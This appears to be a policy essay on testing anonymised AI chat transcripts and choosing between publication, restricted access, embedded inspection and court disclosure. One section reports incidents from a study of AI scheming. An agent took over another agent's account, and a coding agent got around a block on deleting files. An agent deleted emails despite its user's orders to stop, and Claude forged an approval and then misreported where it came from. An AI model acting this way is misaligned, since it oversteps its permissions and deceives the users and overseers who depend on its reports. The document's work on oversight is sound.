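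Clustering is likely to hide a serious but rare failure. Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. If an assistant gave dangerous advice about lithium to 12 people, a system with that threshold would discard the cases or merge them into a large cluster about medicines, where nothing would show that the advice was wrong.

Differential privacy makes this loss unavoidable. Suppose a release raises an alarm 90% of the time when a particular dangerous conversation is in the data, and 1% of the time when it is not. The probabilities differ by a factor of 90, so, ignoring δ, ε must be at least 4.5. A release with an ε of 0.04 therefore cannot reliably report a single incident, however serious.

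An overseer also cannot check the summaries against the conversations, so errors are hard to catch. Anthropic (2026) found that some of its partners' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. According to the appendix, a question that asks for a problem in every conversation will produce one, so the results can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. Anthropic also withheld or edited descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, but a safety auditor would particularly want to see those descriptions.

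## Testing a set of transcripts before release

A publisher that has redacted, shuffled or summarised its transcripts still has to check whether the treatment worked on its own data. The most direct way is to attack the treated text before release, trying to recover prompts and authors that the publisher already knows. Official guidance in Britain and the EU supports this kind of test, but the publisher has to choose the sample size, the attacker and the pass mark.

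### What official guidance asks for

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires a "motivated intruder" test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will question people who may know more. This could be a journalist, an estranged partner, a stalker or a researcher who wants to expose weak anonymisation. A correct educated guess counts as identification only if the intruder has some certainty about it.

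*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test of this kind that the Office for National Statistics ran before the UK published its 2011 census. Eighteen intruders, nearly all of them staff, each spent about three and a half hours with tables for an area they had chosen and a separate laptop for searching the web. They made more than 50 claims to have found someone and stated their confidence in each. The team checked every claim against the scanned census forms. Claims made with 60–79% confidence were right 67% of the time, but claims made with at least 80% confidence were right only 47% of the time. The office expected most claims to be wrong, because it had deliberately swapped some households between areas.

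For the EU, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a publisher checks whether the data contains a unique combination of details about one person, whether a reader can link it to other data about that person, and whether a reader can infer something specific and meaningful about them. If none of these is true, the publisher can treat the data as anonymous. Otherwise, it must examine whether a reader could actually single someone out. Most transcripts will need this further step, because almost any conversation of more than a few sentences is unique.

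In these documents, the ICO lists chatbots among an intruder's sources, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks faster and cheaper. But the motivated intruder is still a person with a reason to look for somebody, while an agent can work through a million records without any such reason. In the census test, only one claim linked a table to information found online, and it was wrong. Web-search agents have since named people from interview transcripts, which contain far more detail than a census table.

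### A procedure that someone else can repeat

Suppose a company wants to publish a million replies from a health assistant, one from each user. It has deleted the users' messages and had a model rewrite the replies. A reviewer could test the file in seven steps:

1. Fix the file in its final format and list every field, including times, language labels, model names, file paths and the order of the records.
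2. Name the likely readers and write down what each already knows. A stranger may have only web search, while a colleague may know about a user's tremor and an insurer may hold customer records.
3. Set a limit for each kind of loss, and decide what will happen if the file exceeds it.
4. Draw a random sample of users, with extra users from rare groups and extra users with long histories if the file contains any. Keep their true prompts, attributes and names away from the attackers.
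5. Attack the treated text. Try to reconstruct prompts, infer attributes, link records and name their authors, giving the attacker what each reader from step 2 would know.
6. Repeat the attacks on control records, to measure how often the attacker succeeds without help from the user's own text.
7. Have people check every hit against the true answers without knowing which records are controls.

The reviewer should record the prompts, model versions, search results and sampling method, since web pages and commercial models change. Both regulators also expect the publisher to document its assessment.

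The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody will be motivated to attack, because motives are hard to judge and can change. Its list of possible intruders includes friends, neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals, though not all of them matter for every release.

Step 5 involves much more than searching for names and phone numbers. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, counts a person as re-identified if an attacker recovers even one direct identifier, such as a phone number. If the attacker recovers none, it estimates the risk from the indirect identifiers the attacker guessed correctly. A test that checked only for direct identifiers would pass a reply about a night porter who takes lithium, even though the job and the medication could help identify the person.

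Testing puts users at risk, because a successful attack reveals a user's real name. The census team locked away its intruders' notes and wiped the laptops after each session. An agent used for the test also sends details from the transcripts to a search company, and to the model's provider unless the reviewer runs the model locally.

### Setting the limit

A useful limit specifies the attacker, the kind of loss and what the reviewer will count. For example, the company might decide to publish only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that a web-search agent would correctly name fewer than 0.1% of users.

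Existing thresholds are of little use. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, cite a re-identification risk of 0.09 from the 2016 guidelines of Ontario's privacy commissioner. If every user in a file of a million faced that risk, an attacker could expect to identify 90,000 of them. The commissioner replaced those guidelines in October 2025 (law firm Carters, *Ontario IPC Releases Updated De-Identification Guidelines to Strengthen Responsible Data Use*, 2025), but the new ones are for structured data such as spreadsheets.

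The EDPB says the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the dataset, so a low average is not enough. It sets no percentage for this. If a few people remain identifiable, the publisher must treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles those people's records separately. An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person. But in one of the draft's examples, an attacker infers several salaries and gets one employee's right but can't tell which one is right. The EDPB does not count that attack as effective.

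Huang, Haffari and colleagues propose a way to assess each document separately. The reviewer first runs an attacker on documents whose subjects are known and, for each one, adds up the probabilities the attacker assigns to the true person and to everyone ranked above them. With 100 documents and a 95% target, the cutoff is the 96th smallest of these totals. For a new document, the reviewer computes the same total for every candidate and lists the candidates whose totals are at or below the cutoff. This list will include the true person at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new documents resemble the old ones and the true person is among the candidates. The publisher can then withhold or further redact any document with a short list.

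A document can be at risk even when its list of candidates is long. In one test on 1,268 court cases, the attacker had only basic metadata about each case, and the typical list contained all 1,268 candidates. Yet the attacker's first guess was right for 5.2% of the documents, compared with 0.08% for a blind guess. When the attacker also had keywords from each case, the typical list shrank to one candidate. The publisher should therefore report both the length of the lists and the share of correct first guesses, for each level of knowledge a reader might have.

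### How many records to test

Suppose the reviewer attacks 300 users' records and none of the attacks succeeds. If an attack would succeed on a share p of all users, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 records without a success, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 exposures in a file of a million records. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records without a success, and that bound still allows up to 1,000 exposures in the same file.

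The table shows how many records the reviewer needs for each bound. The number rises if any attack succeeds.

| Successful attacks | Bound of 1% (10,000 per million) | Bound of 0.1% (1,000 per million) | Bound of 0.01% (100 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The web-search attacks described earlier cost about $0.50 to $4 per attempt, so testing 3,000 users would cost roughly $1,500 to $12,000 for each attacker. Most companies that hold a million transcripts can afford this.

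Published results often rest on much smaller samples. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal details with invented ones, and an attacking model recovered none of the originals in a trial of 100 queries. If the queries were independent, this supports an upper bound of about 3% on the recovery rate. The best result for the rewriting method AURA was no identifications among 53 transcripts, which gives an upper bound of about 5.5% on the identification rate.

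AURA's test was more informative than its size suggests because it used only the interviews that an earlier attack had solved, about 4% of the collection. 5.5% of those interviews is about 0.2% of the whole collection. A publisher can save effort in the same way by attacking the original text first and concentrating on the records where the attack succeeds. But the 0.2% figure assumes that nobody could identify the other 1,197 interviewees, and a stronger attacker might identify some of them.

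The calculation also requires independent records. If 300 conversations came from only 30 users, the reviewer has tested 30 people, so the bound is closer to 10% of users than to 1%.

### Rare groups and long histories

A random sample can miss a small group. Suppose 0.5% of users have a rare disease, and the treated replies expose every one of them. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of these users, in which case the file would pass even though 5,000 people are exposed. To support a 1% bound for this group, the reviewer must test about 300 people from it.

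The extra samples should cover groups the treatment is likely to work badly for, such as people with unusual jobs, speakers of languages that are rare in the file, and people whose names masking software tends to miss. The reviewer should report the results for these groups separately, or weight them by each group's share of users, because adding them unweighted to the random sample would distort the average.

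The reviewer should test long histories separately because small risks add up, as they did over Nadia's ten conversations. A 0.1% risk per conversation, if independent, becomes 18% over 200 conversations. The reviewer should therefore sample users rather than conversations, and give the attacker everything in the release from each sampled user. If the publisher has shuffled the conversations, the reviewer should also test how well an attacker can regroup them by user. Comparing the results with those from the worst case, where the attacker is given the correct groups, shows how much protection the shuffle adds.

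### Choosing a strong enough attacker

A clean result may only mean that the attacker was weak. Wen and Li's masking test, on 143 synthetic interviews that at least one model could already solve, shows how much the choice of attacker matters. The table gives the share of interviews for which each of four of their 12 model configurations gave the right name.

| Attacker | Original text | After masking |
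|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no web search | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with web search | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 97% | 85% |

A reviewer who used only the first model might conclude that masking had left 6% of these people identifiable. Running the attack on the original text would reveal the mistake. The model fails on 89% of the unprotected interviews, so its failures on the masked ones can't show that masking works.

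Refusals can also make transcripts look better protected than they are. When Wen and Li told the models not to re-identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, but its searches still retrieved the right person's name for 62% of the interviews. The reviewer should record refusals separately from failed attempts and read the search logs as well as the final answers.

The attacker must also be a different model from the one that guided the rewriting, which may miss the same clues twice. In its tests with Qwen models, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* chose which details to hide using a model that was not one of the three attackers.

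Some facts, such as stored memories, leave only faint traces in the responses, and a trained classifier can find more of these than a general model reading the text. The publisher has the true prompts, so it can train such a classifier on its own records, which few outsiders could do. It should train and test on different users, or the classifier may learn to recognise people rather than the facts it is meant to detect.

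A fixed judge is still useful for comparing versions of a release because its standards stay the same, but the release decision should depend on the strongest attacker the reviewer can run.

### Guesses, controls and checks

An attacker allowed many guesses will succeed more often, but a reader may not know which guess to believe. The reviewer should report the success rate for the first guess and for a fixed number of guesses, such as three, along with the wrong guesses. Asking the attacker to state its confidence shows whether it can tell which of its guesses are correct, which matters under both regulators' guidance.

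Tests for attributes need a control because common conditions are easy to guess without the user's reply. Suppose an attacker with three guesses names the right condition for 60 of 300 users. The reviewer then swaps each reply for a different user's, and the attacker still names the original user's condition 45 times. The user's own reply therefore adds only 15 successes, or 5 percentage points. If the two runs were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so the replies could add anywhere from nothing to 11 points. Measuring a small difference takes more records than ruling out a high rate of exposure.

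The EDPB describes a similar control, in which the publisher produces the release with and without one person's records. If a reader can draw the same inference from both versions, the inference comes from general knowledge or from data about other people. This comparison works well for summaries and synthetic transcripts, where one person's influence is hard to trace. It is less useful for a file of individual replies, because removing a person's records also removes the text being tested.

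A person needs to check the hits because automated judges make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in their redaction benchmark, missed 1.45% of the statements that the original texts supported and wrongly accepted 2.62% after the supporting evidence had been removed. At the second rate, a test of 3,000 harmless records with one statement each would produce about 79 false alarms. The reviewer should also check some of the attacks that seem to have failed, because missed exposures make the bound too low. If the attack and judge together find only half of the exposures that a determined reader would find, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%.

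A test should count wrong names separately. When Wen and Li's agents retrieved the right name but gave a different answer, 82% of those answers named another specific person. A test that counts only correct identifications would score these cases as harmless, although a reader might attribute somebody's medical history to a stranger.

### Why a pass expires

Each time the publisher adjusts the redaction after a failed test, the new version should be tested on a fresh sample. The adjustment can remove the clues that the attacker found in the old sample and leave similar ones elsewhere in the file. Repeated tests also make a pass by chance more likely. If the true exposure rate stayed at 1%, each test of 300 new records would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing, and there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten tests found nothing. The publisher should report every attempt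 and require a larger sample after a failure.

A pass applies only to the format and attacker tested. On the court cases, Huang, Haffari and colleagues' candidate lists included the right case 96.5% of the time when the format stayed the same. When they set the cutoff on one version of the text and applied it to a version with different redaction, this fell to 92.3%, below the 95% target. In a test on blogs, reducing the number of each author's other posts that the attacker had from ten to one lowered the figure from 94% to 83.5%. Adding a timestamp or restoring a user number after the test could matter much more, because either might link records that the attacker in the test had to treat separately.

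Attacks on the same file can become more effective as models improve. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 27% of Wen and Li's masked interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 79%. Companies and outside reviewers can rerun an old test with new models if they have kept the sample and the true answers secure.

The ICO tells publishers to reassess the risk when new attacks appear, when other organisations release data that could help an intruder, when the purpose of the data changes, and before giving access to new recipients. It also warns that public data is almost impossible to retract. In one of its examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years, then refuses a request for them in the fourth because the programme has shrunk and press coverage has made its participants easier to identify. Anyone who kept the figures from the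 first three years still has them.

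## Choosing between publication, restricted sharing and supervised inspection

A company can avoid much of the risk of a public release by limiting who reads the transcripts and where they read them, but the public then has to trust those few readers. The right amount of access depends on what the readers need to find out.

### What overseers need transcripts for

To find misconduct that nobody has reported, an overseer has to search many conversations, most of them harmless. To check a company's claim, for example that its assistant rarely gives dangerous medical advice, the overseer needs a random sample that the company did not pick. Someone investigating an incident needs only a few conversations, but also everything the model could read in them, including the system prompt, stored memories and tool results. A study of how people use a system may need only counts, which the company can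 compute without showing anyone a conversation.

A release that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, an investigator who has only cluster descriptions cannot examine an individual dangerous reply.

### What public transcripts have revealed

The best recent argument for openness comes from conversations that users published themselves. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that matched their search terms and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents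 that scored at least 5.

They did this without any AI company's permission and report that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, had captured only a small fraction of the incidents. In one case, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, a coding agent noticed it could not delete certain files and found a way to delete them anyway.

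Many of the 698 incidents have weak evidence. Almost three-quarters scored exactly 5, which the scoring guide uses when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Screenshots are easy to fake, much more so than a link to a chat on the company's own website, although the link may not show the user's stored memories or custom instructions.

Researchers also cannot tell from public posts how often something happens. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Models may have become more likely to scheme, but people may also have used more agents or become quicker to report incidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many conversations contained no incident, and only the companies have that figure.

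Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and account numbers before examining the posts, but their paper links to each post it uses as an example, so a reader can open the original and see who wrote it. This probably matters little to people who posted to raise an alarm, though they cannot consent for a colleague whose name appears in the screenshot. It would matter a great deal if researchers applied the same method to transcripts whose users had not chosen to publish them.

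### Why a reply often needs its prompt

The incident with the highest score, 8 out of 9, began when an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Nobody could tell from the post alone whether the agent had come up with this attack or its owner had ordered it. The owner later released the agent's system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave this way. That makes malicious instructions less likely, though the owner could have given them elsewhere.

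In some of the other incidents, an agent's actions look acceptable until a reader sees what the user said. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Without the user's messages, it would appear to be tidying an inbox. In another incident, Claude wrote itself an approval that ended "Please deploy", published a website, and then told the user that the approval had come from them. A reader who cannot see the user's real messages cannot tell whether the user gave that approval.

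Ordinary advice has the same problem. "Take your next tablet at the usual time" is sensible for someone who has missed one dose of lithium but dangerous for someone who has just taken five.

Some replies are bad whatever the question was, such as one that contains instructions for a bomb or cites a court case that does not exist. Readers can find these if only the responses are published. Where the question matters, a publisher could add a short label describing it, such as "user reports an overdose". But that label reveals a sensitive fact about the user, and readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

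### Six forms of access

The table compares the main options. A company can combine them, for example by letting inspectors read the original transcripts and publishing only counts.

| Option | Who reads | What they see | Main safeguards | What readers can check | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Anyone, indefinitely | Redacted prompts and replies | Redaction, and testing before release | Individual exchanges, and other people's analyses of them | Whatever redaction missed, with no way to recall copies |
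| Response-only release | Anyone, indefinitely | Replies | Removal of users' messages, redaction of replies | Replies that are wrong whatever the question | Facts that replies repeat or imply |
| Researcher access under contract | Named researchers | Agreed fields | Contract, secure computers, limits on copying | Conduct and rates within the sample supplied | Anything a researcher copies, loses or has to hand to a court |
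| Court production | Lawyers and experts, then the public if a judge unseals the records | Whatever the judge orders | Protective order, sealing, redaction | Facts in dispute | Private matters unrelated to the case |
| Queries on the company's systems | Researchers, who receive only results | Counts or summaries | Minimum group sizes, noise, checks on output | Common patterns | Small groups, and facts exposed by planted conversations |
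| Embedded inspection | Approved staff from an outside evaluator | Original records within an agreed scope | Company devices and premises, redaction of reports | Most things the company lets them see | What inspectors remember, and trade secrets |

Unlike redaction, a contract relies on the researcher's honesty and the security of the researcher's computers, because a researcher who has promised not to identify anyone may still be able to do so. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

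Even a careful evaluator can attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near-misses. If inspectors read records on the company's premises instead of taking copies away, attackers have one fewer organisation to steal them from.

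Researchers can also ask users directly for their conversations. Zaman and Hoque collected ChatGPT histories from people in four countries who chose to donate them, whereas users whose conversations appear in a company's dataset may never have chosen to take part. But volunteers may use chatbots differently from other users, and they cannot consent for the friends, patients or colleagues they write about.

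### Transcripts without real users

Many of the transcripts that matter to safety researchers come from tests in which a person or another model plays the user. If Nadia and her lithium are invented, nobody needs to hide her diagnosis. The company may still want to protect the system prompt, and some replies may contain hazardous material, such as instructions for making a weapon. The test questions may also need protection, because a developer who trains a model on them can raise its score without making it safer.

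Dangerous instructions and test questions are easier to handle than a stranger's medical history. A publisher can replace the dangerous steps in a reply with a description and keep some of the test questions private. It should first check that the users in the tests are invented, since developers may base tests on real conversations. An agent with web access can also bring real people's details into its tool results.

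Conversations between a company's staff and its unreleased models need different treatment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to examine whether models at OpenAI undermine attempts to control them, including when staff use them internally. These conversations may mention colleagues by name or discuss unreleased products. Staff should at least know that outside evaluators may read what they write.

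Test transcripts cannot fully replace records of real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and that some experiments use artificial situations that encourage bad behaviour. A publisher that releases its test transcripts widely may therefore still need to let someone inspect real ones.

### Inspectors inside the companies

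Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic is giving the team access rather than publishing the information because, it says, some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, so any user's conversation that METR sees should stay unpublished. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

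Earlier reviews gave Anthropic more control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could block their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data and could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

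OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce staff have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. They can use several models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and examine many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. These transcripts come mainly from the company's own tests, so the pilot shows little about how an assessor would handle users' conversations.

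OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and equipment, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the report may not include anything about models that exist only inside the company. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management team can compare it with the redacted version, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

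OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, as does Transluce itself. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

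Narrow access limits what an inspector can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in development or in the company's internal use. Likewise, an inspector who sees only transcripts the company has selected cannot rule out misconduct in the rest.

Inspection also requires outsiders to trust the inspector instead of the company. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it can reach unwelcome conclusions, but it doesn't show that METR has independent authority, which would require a law or a contract that the company cannot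 end at will.

This arrangement makes outside verification hard, as a British parliamentary committee found when it asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it is commercially sensitive and could help other developers. The letter adds, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the work to test the first evaluator's conclusions without publishing the evidence.

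### What courts have ordered

Courts can compel a company to hand over transcripts that it would not share voluntarily. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to The New York Times and other news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, accepting that conversations containing none of the news organisations' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

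A file containing only suspected copying cannot show how common copying is, because it has no denominator. The study of posts on X had the same limitation. But the order also gives the other side's lawyers and experts access to millions of conversations with no copying. Removing names does not reliably prevent identification, as the attacks on published interviews showed, so the users in those conversations depend heavily on the protective order, which limits who can read them and for what purpose.

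A decision of 3 December 2026 goes further by making conversations public. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the February shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep the attacker's chats secret. She called a blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the chats, and set their release for 8 December.

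Corley allowed narrow redactions. Conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making weapons and explosives stay out of the release while the parties work out a proposal for sealing them. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some identifying information will also stay sealed. But Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Nobody could judge those replies without knowing what the user had told ChatGPT about herself.

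OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. The lack of privacy claims is limited reassurance, because people the attacker mentioned may not know they appear in the chats and so could not have objected. A court could address this by asking an independent lawyer to read the file on their behalf before its release.

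Regulators with legal powers may also have to go to court, and can wait a long time for records. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shootings, and that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

### Disclosure and privacy

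Supporters of disclosure can argue that it tells the public what it would not otherwise know. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shootings, but did not alert the police, for which Altman later apologised. The attacker opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT. If OpenAI alone could read the chats, no one else could judge whether its warnings, replies and decisions had been adequate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a similar case for public transcripts, which outsiders can study without first reaching an agreement with the company under scrutiny.

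The privacy argument is strongest when the person exposed has done nothing that anyone needs to investigate. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a teenager who sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. Mike Morgan, a partner at a law firm involved in the case, warned that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a parent or therapist, without realising they could end up in an expert's report. Morgan also said the messages did not affect the outcome of the case.

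The supporters' best reply is that courts routinely examine private records and can limit who sees them. This is convincing for a handful of relevant messages, but less so for a whole chat history, which may cover years of unrelated worries. Users who expect strangers to read their conversations may also stop asking about overdoses or abuse, and the remaining transcripts would then mislead overseers.

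In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuit, the main question is what OpenAI's product said and what the company did about it, whereas in the teenager's lawsuit, his opponents wanted evidence about him. An overseer who wants to judge a model needs the user's message as context but seldom needs to know who the user is. Masking names while keeping the medical or emotional details suits that purpose better than publishing the whole record.

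OpenAI's appeals to privacy also deserve some suspicion when the same records could damage the company in court. Users still have a real interest in privacy, but OpenAI should not be the only one speaking for them.

Companies may already let more people read conversations than users expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. These claims are unproven, but if they are true, an access policy that covers only researchers and auditors would leave out a much larger group of readers. A company should apply the same rules to its contractors, including limits on what each can open and a record of what each has read.

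### From a purpose to an access rule

Suppose a health regulator wants to check a company's claim that fewer than one in 1,000 of its assistant's replies about lithium are dangerous. The company holds 200,000 conversations about lithium from the past year. Each is from a different user and has one reply to assess.

Inspection on the company's premises best fits the regulator's purpose. Summaries would hide the rare failures that the regulator is looking for, and replies alone would not show what the user had taken. Publishing the prompts would expose 200,000 people's probable diagnoses, even though two pharmacists could answer the regulator's question by reading a sample.

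Next, the regulator decides which fields the pharmacists need. They must see the user's message, the reply, earlier turns, any stored memories the model could read, and the system prompt. The company must keep doses, symptoms and the time between events, but it can replace names, workplaces and towns with placeholders and shift the dates. The pharmacists could still guess who some users are, but only two pharmacists will see the records, and they cannot take copies away.

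The regulator, not the company, must draw the sample. If the pharmacists read 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous reply, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which supports the claim. If they find nine, the estimated rate is 0.3%. A sample of this size would contain nine or more dangerous replies about 0.4% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, so the company's claim would be hard to defend.

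Before the inspection, the regulator should also check that the log is complete. Its staff could hold 50 conversations with the assistant through ordinary accounts and then look for them in the log. If the company had lost or removed 10% of conversations at random, the chance that all 50 would still be there would be about 0.5%. This test would not catch a company that removed only dangerous replies, unless some of the 50 conversations had produced one. The regulator could also compare the log with backups or billing records.

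The resulting rule could read as follows:

- Two named pharmacists with no financial tie to the company may read 3,000 conversations, drawn at random by the regulator, on company computers for 30 days.
- They may ask to see a masked detail if they cannot judge a reply without it. The regulator and the company both keep a record of each request.
- They may publish the number of dangerous replies, their method and descriptions of typical errors. The company may remove personal details and trade secrets, and the pharmacists may say that it did.
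- The company may not use the conversations' selection for review to investigate or penalise the users.

When a pharmacist finds a dangerous reply, the user who received it may still be following it. The placeholders prevent the pharmacist from contacting that user, so the rule must also require the company to use its key to do so the same day.

If a user had died after following the assistant's advice, the regulator would need a different rule. Investigators would read far fewer conversations but see every field, including exact times, and the user's family should have a say in what becomes public. If the regulator only wanted to know how many people ask about lithium, the company could count them itself without anyone reading the conversations.
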